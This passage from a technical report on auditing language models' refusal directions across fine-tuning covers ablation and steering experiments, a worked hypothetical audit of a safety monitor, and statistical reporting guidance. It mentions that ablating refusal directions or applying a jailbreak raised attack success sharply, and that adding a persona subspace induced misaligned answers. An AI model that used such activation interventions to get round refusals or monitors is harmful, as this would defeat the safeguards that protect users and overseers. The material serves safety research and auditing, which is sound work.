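Separation and harmful compliance also change at different times. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, the median separation had fallen to 0.50 of its original value after 25 of 200 steps, and it ended at 0.45. Harmful compliance had risen by only 9 points at step 25, out of an eventual 22. An auditor comparing the step-25 checkpoint with the final one could therefore find nearly unchanged geometry even though compliance had risen another 13 points.

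### Testing persistence by intervention

An auditor can insert the old direction into the later checkpoint and see whether it still works, instead of asking whether a new direction resembles it. Coalson and Hong (2026) did this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, using models they had trained to refuse in several independent ways. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it, and repeats this ten times, blocking all earlier directions each time.

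They then added the stored directions, one at a time, to the final model's activations on harmless prompts. They also measured whether each direction was more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

| Model | Directions that cut compliance below 80% | Directions that cut it below 10% | Directions significantly more active on harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
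| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 | 2 | 7 |

In the last column, a difference counts as significant if its 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero. With ten directions, chance would produce about 0.25 such results per model, so it can't explain seven or eight. But a significant difference can still be small. In Llama, the last five directions had a cosine of about zero with the activations on all the prompts, so at least three of its eight differences are probably tiny. The compliance test is more informative, because it shows that some directions from early in training still cause refusals after many further updates.

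Joint ablation tests whether the model depends on those directions. Ablating all ten in Llama raised attack success on 200 harmful requests from 0% to 1% (95% interval 0.3% to 3.6%). In a comparison model, whose training had blocked only the latest direction each time, the same test raised attack success from 0% to 97%. Both models had several directions that could induce refusal, but only joint ablation revealed that the first could still refuse without any of the ten. Running the same test on the Llama checkpoint that kept refusing after single-direction ablation would help show whether it, too, has several routes to refusal.

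Coalson and Hong also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with a different defence. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals) had suppressed its refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded on 82% of requests. Restoring the direction lowered the success rate to 0%. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length, which left the rate at 80%, so the size of the disturbance to the activations doesn't explain the effect.

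### Intervening on a subspace before and after fine-tuning

Nadaf ran a similar test with a subspace to find out why narrow harmful advice can make a model broadly misaligned. Nadaf ran the same answers through the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Nadaf then took the leading directions of the difference in activations as a persona subspace and fixed it before running the interventions.

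| Intervention | Result with the persona subspace | Result with a random control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove it throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% (95% interval 21.3–34.6%) to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add it to the unmodified model | Misaligned answers rise from 0.0% to 45.4% as the dose increases | No increase |
| Remove it from a fine-tuned model while it answers | 36.0% of the misalignment disappears (16.6–51.9%) | −1.6% |

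The dose–response curve for the second intervention had a slope of 2.21, with an interval from 0.50 to 3.98. Together, these results make it hard to dismiss the subspace as just a by-product of misalignment. But removing the subspace throughout training had a very different effect from removing it afterwards. In the last row, which is closest to an audit of a finished checkpoint, the subspace accounts for about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf can't tell whether the rest remains because misalignment also arises through other routes or because the intervention was weaker.

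The random controls match the tested subspace in rank for removal and in length for addition. Misalignment after removing the random subspace was 0.993 times its level without any removal (interval 0.924 to 1.070), so the removal made almost no difference. However, like the random direction in Zhong and Li's control, a random subspace holds very little of the activation variance, and Nadaf acknowledges that no control matched the persona subspace's share. Each random control was also a single draw, so its interval covers variation between prompts but not between random subspaces.

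The 0.0% result comes from 2,100 answers to 83 questions. If the questions are the independent units, zero out of 83 is compatible with up to 3.5% of similar questions producing misaligned answers (this report's calculation). The model also stopped learning the narrow task, and its score for following the harmful advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may therefore have removed the ability to play a bad character rather than misalignment specifically. All the results come from one model.

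An attempt to remove the subspace from the model's weights shows why a geometric check after a repair isn't enough. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again after the edit, about 97% of it lay within the one the edit was meant to remove. Adding it to the activations brought misalignment back at the same dose as before.

### Tests to add to a geometric comparison

To turn a measured rotation into a claim about safety, an auditor needs three further kinds of evidence:

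1. **Behaviour on held-out prompts.** Both checkpoints should answer the same harmful and harmless requests, none of which the auditor used to compute the direction or choose the layer. The report should state what counts as a failure, because a model can decline to refuse and still answer safely. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a small Llama model became less harmful between the first and fifth passes through its training data, even though it complied more often.
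2. **Intervention with matched controls.** In the fine-tuned checkpoint, the auditor should ablate both the base direction and the newly extracted one, then add the base direction on harmless prompts to see whether it still causes refusals. For ablation, the controls should hold as much activation variance as the tested direction. For addition, they should have the same length. Several random draws are better than one, and if ablation has little effect, the auditor should try other layers and joint ablation before concluding that refusal doesn't depend on the direction.
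3. **Length and separation as well as angle.** The auditor should report the corrected cosine with the length ratio, and measure the gap between the classes relative to their spread at both the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

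## A complete audit worked through with numbers

The following audit is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to check. A developer has fine-tuned a chat model on 5,000 customer-service dialogues in which the agent never refuses a request. The developer's safety monitor projects activations onto the base model's refusal direction. The developer wants to know whether the monitor still works on the fine-tuned model, and whether the lack of refusals in the training data had any effect.

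### Claims and margins

Before extracting a direction, the auditor writes down two claims:

1. In this checkpoint, the refusal direction is close enough to the base model's for the monitor to stay in use. The margins are a corrected cosine of at least 0.90, a length ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, and a change in harmful compliance of at most 3 percentage points either way.
2. Training on dialogues without refusals turns the direction further from the base model's than training on matched dialogues with refusals.

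At a cosine of 0.90, the monitor would still pick up 90% of a signal along the new direction.

Published claims that a changed model is equivalent to the original rarely include a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims from papers, model cards and vendor documents, and found none with a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number, but it was a measured result.

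The claims also have to name the layer and token position, because the result can depend on them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal directions account for differences in which jailbreaks work on which models. They decided beforehand that a correlation of at least 0.5 would mean the difference "runs through" the direction, and one between 0.3 and 0.5 would mean it does so only "partly". For the same 72 pairs of models, the correlation was 0.306 at one site and 0.575 at another. They had chosen the second site using other models, so they hadn't picked it for its result on these pairs. The auditor likewise chooses a site using a separate set of pilot prompts, and settles on layer 14 and the last token of the chat template.

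### Prompts

The main set has 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. Each class covers 200 topics, with two prompts per topic. When the set is split in half, both prompts on a topic stay in the same half.

The auditor also checks how else the two classes differ. Chang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, which token came last explained almost all the variation along that direction. In their data, 84% of the harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that a classifier given only which words a prompt contained could separate a refusal dataset almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993.

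A high split-half cosine doesn't rule out this problem. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, the sentiment direction at one layer had a split-half cosine of 0.943, but it also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. The auditor therefore matches the two classes for length and final punctuation.

### From inner products to a rotation

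The auditor divides each class into two halves of 200 prompts, computes a direction from each half in each checkpoint, repeats this for several hundred splits, and averages the results. The inner product between the two halves' directions is 1.00 in the base checkpoint and 0.81 in the fine-tuned one. It is 0.72 when the two directions come from opposite halves and different checkpoints. The squared length of one half's direction is 1.25 in the base checkpoint and 1.08 in the fine-tuned one.

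| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split-half cosine, base | 1.00/1.25 | 0.80 |
| Split-half cosine, fine-tuned | 0.81/1.08 | 0.75 |
| Raw cosine between checkpoints, disjoint halves | 0.72/√(1.25 × 1.08) | 0.62 |
| No-change reference for that cosine | √(0.80 × 0.75) | 0.775 |
| Corrected cosine | 0.72/√(1.00 × 0.81) | 0.80 |
| Length ratio | √(0.81/1.00) | 0.90 |

With this much noise, two estimates of an unchanged direction would have a cosine of only 0.775. Dividing the raw cosine of 0.62 by 0.775 gives a corrected cosine of 0.80, which is a turn of 37 degrees. Without the correction, the turn would appear to be 52 degrees.

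This no-change reference applies only because the two directions come from different prompts. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* calculated a similar reference for comparing original texts with versions translated into English and back. All 15 comparisons exceeded it, probably because the two versions shared their content and therefore some of their errors.

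If the auditor had used all 400 prompts per class in both checkpoints, the expected cosine would have been about 0.82 with an error correlation of 0.95. That is above the fine-tuned checkpoint's split-half cosine of 0.75, so the auditor would have reported no movement under Varshney's rule for quantized models.

Resampling whole topics gives a standard error of 0.03 for the corrected cosine and 0.04 for the length ratio.

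| Result | Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected cosine | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.86 | At least 0.90 |
| Length ratio | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.97 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.80 to 1.25 |

The direction has turned too far for the monitor. It is also detectably shorter, but by an amount the auditor had already declared unimportant.

### Training runs and controls

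The second claim is about the training data, so one checkpoint isn't enough. The developer repeats the fine-tuning with two more seeds, then trains three controls on the same customer questions. The answers in the control data are of similar length and decline a request where company policy requires it.

The controls also get the same number of training updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had trained their task-only models for 936 updates per task, compared with 1,032 for the models that also received safety data. They therefore added a control that received the same batches and 1,032 updates but learned nothing from the safety examples.

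| Training | Corrected cosines with the base direction | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogues without refusals | 0.80, 0.84, 0.77 | 0.803 | 0.035 |
| Matched control | 0.93, 0.95, 0.91 | 0.930 | 0.020 |

The difference between the means is 0.127, with a standard error of √(0.035²/3 + 0.020²/3) = 0.023. With only three runs per condition, the usual multiplier of 1.96 would make the interval too narrow. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives a multiplier of about 3.1 and an interval from about 0.05 to 0.20. This interval excludes zero, so the data support the second claim. The calculation relies on variation between runs being roughly normal, and the result applies to new runs measured on the same prompts.

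The two means correspond to angles of 37 and 22 degrees from the base direction. Without a direct comparison, the angle between a typical run and a typical control could be anywhere from 15 to 58 degrees, so the 0.13 difference between the means doesn't show how far the missing refusals turned the direction.

Chang and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much the seed alone changes a refusal direction. They gave each of three small base models the same chat and safety training four times, changing only the order of the examples. Refusal directions from different runs of the same base model had an average raw cosine of 0.947. Some of the gap from 1 may be sampling noise, but an auditor shouldn't assume that two seeds give identical directions.

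### Which subspace the data can support

The developer also asks whether the leading principal components of the harmful prompts' activations have moved. In a pilot set of the same size, the five largest eigenvalues are 9, 7, 3, 2.8 and 2.7. The covariance matrices from two halves of the pilot differ by 1.0 in operator norm, so the estimated error of the full-sample covariance matrix is half that, or 0.5.

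| k | Spectral gap | Error divided by gap | Bound on the sine of the largest angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |

At k = 2, the estimated plane is at most about 14 degrees from the true one, provided the error is no more than 0.5. At k = 3, the bound doesn't rule out any angle. At k = 1, the top component narrowly fails the earlier requirement that the error be less than a quarter of the gap. The auditor therefore reports a verdict only for the plane and lists the angles for k = 1 and k = 3 as a sensitivity check.

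The fine-tuned checkpoint has the same error bound of 0.25 at k = 2. The largest principal angle between the two estimated planes is about 24 degrees, with a sine of 0.40. The two errors could total as much as 0.50, so the sine of the true angle lies between 0 and 0.90. The plane may have turned by anywhere from 0 to 64 degrees.

### Refusals on new requests

Both checkpoints answer the same 300 harmful requests, none of which the auditor used for extraction. The base checkpoint complies with 15 and the fine-tuned one with 19, an increase of 1.3 percentage points. But the two checkpoints differ on 22 requests. The fine-tuned checkpoint complies with 13 that the base checkpoint refused, and refuses 9 that the base checkpoint complied with.

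Singh calls the share of changed answers "churn" and recommends reporting it next to the net change. In 145 of 1,707 published comparisons between compressed and original models, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

Churn also determines how many requests an equivalence test needs. Singh's formula for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, if there is truly no net change, is

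n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / margin²

With a churn of 22/300 and a margin of 3 points, this gives about 500 requests, more than the audit used. The 90% interval for the change runs from −1.2 to 3.9 points, which includes zero and extends beyond the margin. The auditor therefore can't claim that compliance rose or that the change stayed within the margin.

### From results to a verdict

The auditor goes down this table and stops at the first condition that a result meets.

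| Verdict | Cosine, length ratio or compliance | Subspace | Results in this audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not determinable | A split-half cosine is below 0.3, or over a tenth of resamples give a negative squared length (cosine and length only) | The error is at least a quarter of the gap in either checkpoint | Subspaces with k = 1, 3 and 4 |
| Equivalent within the margin | The 90% interval lies entirely within the margin | The observed sine plus both error bounds is within the margin | Length |
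| Moved | The 95% interval excludes no change | The observed sine exceeds both error bounds added together | Direction |
| No movement detected | None of the above | None of the above | Plane, harmful compliance |

The order matters because a result can be both detectably different and equivalent within the margin, as the length ratio is here. Singh's counts imply that both were true of 11 of the 1,707 comparisons at a margin of 2 points (calculated here). About 71% were neither, so auditors can expect to report "no movement detected" often.

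An auditor who hasn't set a margin in advance can't choose one afterwards and claim equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin its data would support. Here, the 90% interval for the corrected cosine has a lower end of 0.75, which limits the rotation to about 41 degrees. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits exclusion bounds and treats a result as inconclusive if the bound is too wide to be useful. One of its estimates was close to zero, at −0.08 standard deviations, but the data could rule out only effects larger than 0.43.

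The first claim fails because the direction turned by about 37 degrees, with a 95% interval of 31 to 42. The developer should recompute the monitor's direction from the fine-tuned checkpoint and test it on new prompts. The second claim holds for this base model, dataset and set of prompts. The auditor can't conclude that the model became less safe, because the audit detected no change in harmful compliance.

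### A one-page reporting sheet

Published recommendations cover parts of such an audit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state the scope of a claim, the inputs it covers and its uncertainty over seeds, datasets and analysis choices. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) has a checklist for matching the wording of a claim to its evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable estimates reported without intervals can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. The author checklist reproduced in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) requires authors to say how they calculated their error bars and what variation the bars include.

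The sheet below combines these recommendations with items proposed here.

| Item | Entry for the constructed audit | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | One about this checkpoint, one about the training data | Published: *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* |
| Margin | Cosine at least 0.90, length ratio 0.80 to 1.25, compliance within 3 points, all set in advance | Published: Varshney, Singh |
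| n | 400 prompts per class on 200 topics; number of activation dimensions | Published for prompts and dimensions: Varshney. Proposed here for topics |
| Prompt source | Name and version of each dataset; classes matched for length and final punctuation | Published for source and length: *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, *Concept Direction Reliability*. Proposed here for punctuation |
| Layer rule | Layer 14, last template token, chosen on pilot prompts | Published: *Concept Direction Reliability* |
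| Reliability per checkpoint | Split-half cosines of 0.80 and 0.75; R of 0.89 and 0.86 | Published for the changed model: Varshney. Proposed here for both |
| Spectrum around k | 9, 7, then 3, 2.8, 2.7; error 0.5; k = 2 | Proposed here |
| Intervals | Cosine 0.74 to 0.86, length ratio 0.82 to 0.98, from resampling topics | Published: *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* |
| Runs | Three seeds per condition, with every result listed | Published for seeds: *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Proposed here for listing every result |
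| Controls | Same questions, answer length and training steps, but with refusals | Proposed here, following the practice of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
| Behavioural test | 300 new requests; compliance 5.0% before and 6.3% after; 22 answers changed | Published for churn: Singh. Proposed here as a required item |

Most of these entries take little compute once the auditor has saved the activations. The extra training runs take the most, but an audit that makes no claim about the training data can omit them.

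### When a paper reports only a cosine and n

Most published comparisons leave out the reliability. A reader can measure it if the weights and prompts are public, or at least measure it on the base model if only that model is public. Varshney's measurement of class separation at six layers of a small model took about three minutes on a free cloud GPU.

Otherwise, the reader can try a range of plausible values. For example, none of the audited sources reported how often two models disagree on individual questions, so Singh used the median rate from similar published comparisons, then repeated the calculation with the upper and lower quartiles. At the median, only one of the 11 claims that Singh could assess had too few test questions, and that result did not hold across the whole range between the quartiles.

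Suppose a paper reports a cosine of 0.85 between two refusal directions, each estimated from n = 128 prompts per class. For each assumed value of s, the separation per dimension, the table lists the reliability R = ns²/(ns² + 2) and the range of possible true cosines. The range comes from the limits for shared prompts, which assume that R is the same in both checkpoints.

| Assumed separation per dimension | R | True cosine | Rotation |
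| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.87 | 30° to 32° |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.82 to 1.00 | 4° to 35° |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.62 to 1 | 0° to 52° |

A cosine of x implies movement only if the separation between the classes exceeds a threshold. Setting R equal to x gives that threshold as s = √(2x/(n(1 − x))), which is 0.30 in this example (derived here). The direction almost certainly moved if the prompts were as different as those from AdvBench and Alpaca, but the same cosine might not indicate any movement if the paper used closely matched pairs.

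When n seems to be missing, it may be in the description of the data, as it was for the published cosine of 0.996 between quantized and original models. If a paper names only a dataset, the dataset's size is an upper limit on n.

A reader can't tell from a cosine and n whether the direction became shorter, how the researchers chose the layer, or whether another training run would give the same result. These two numbers are even less informative about a subspace, because its error also depends on the eigenvalues around k. Without those eigenvalues or a split-half comparison, the verdict on the subspace is "not determinable", though the paper's claim may still be true.
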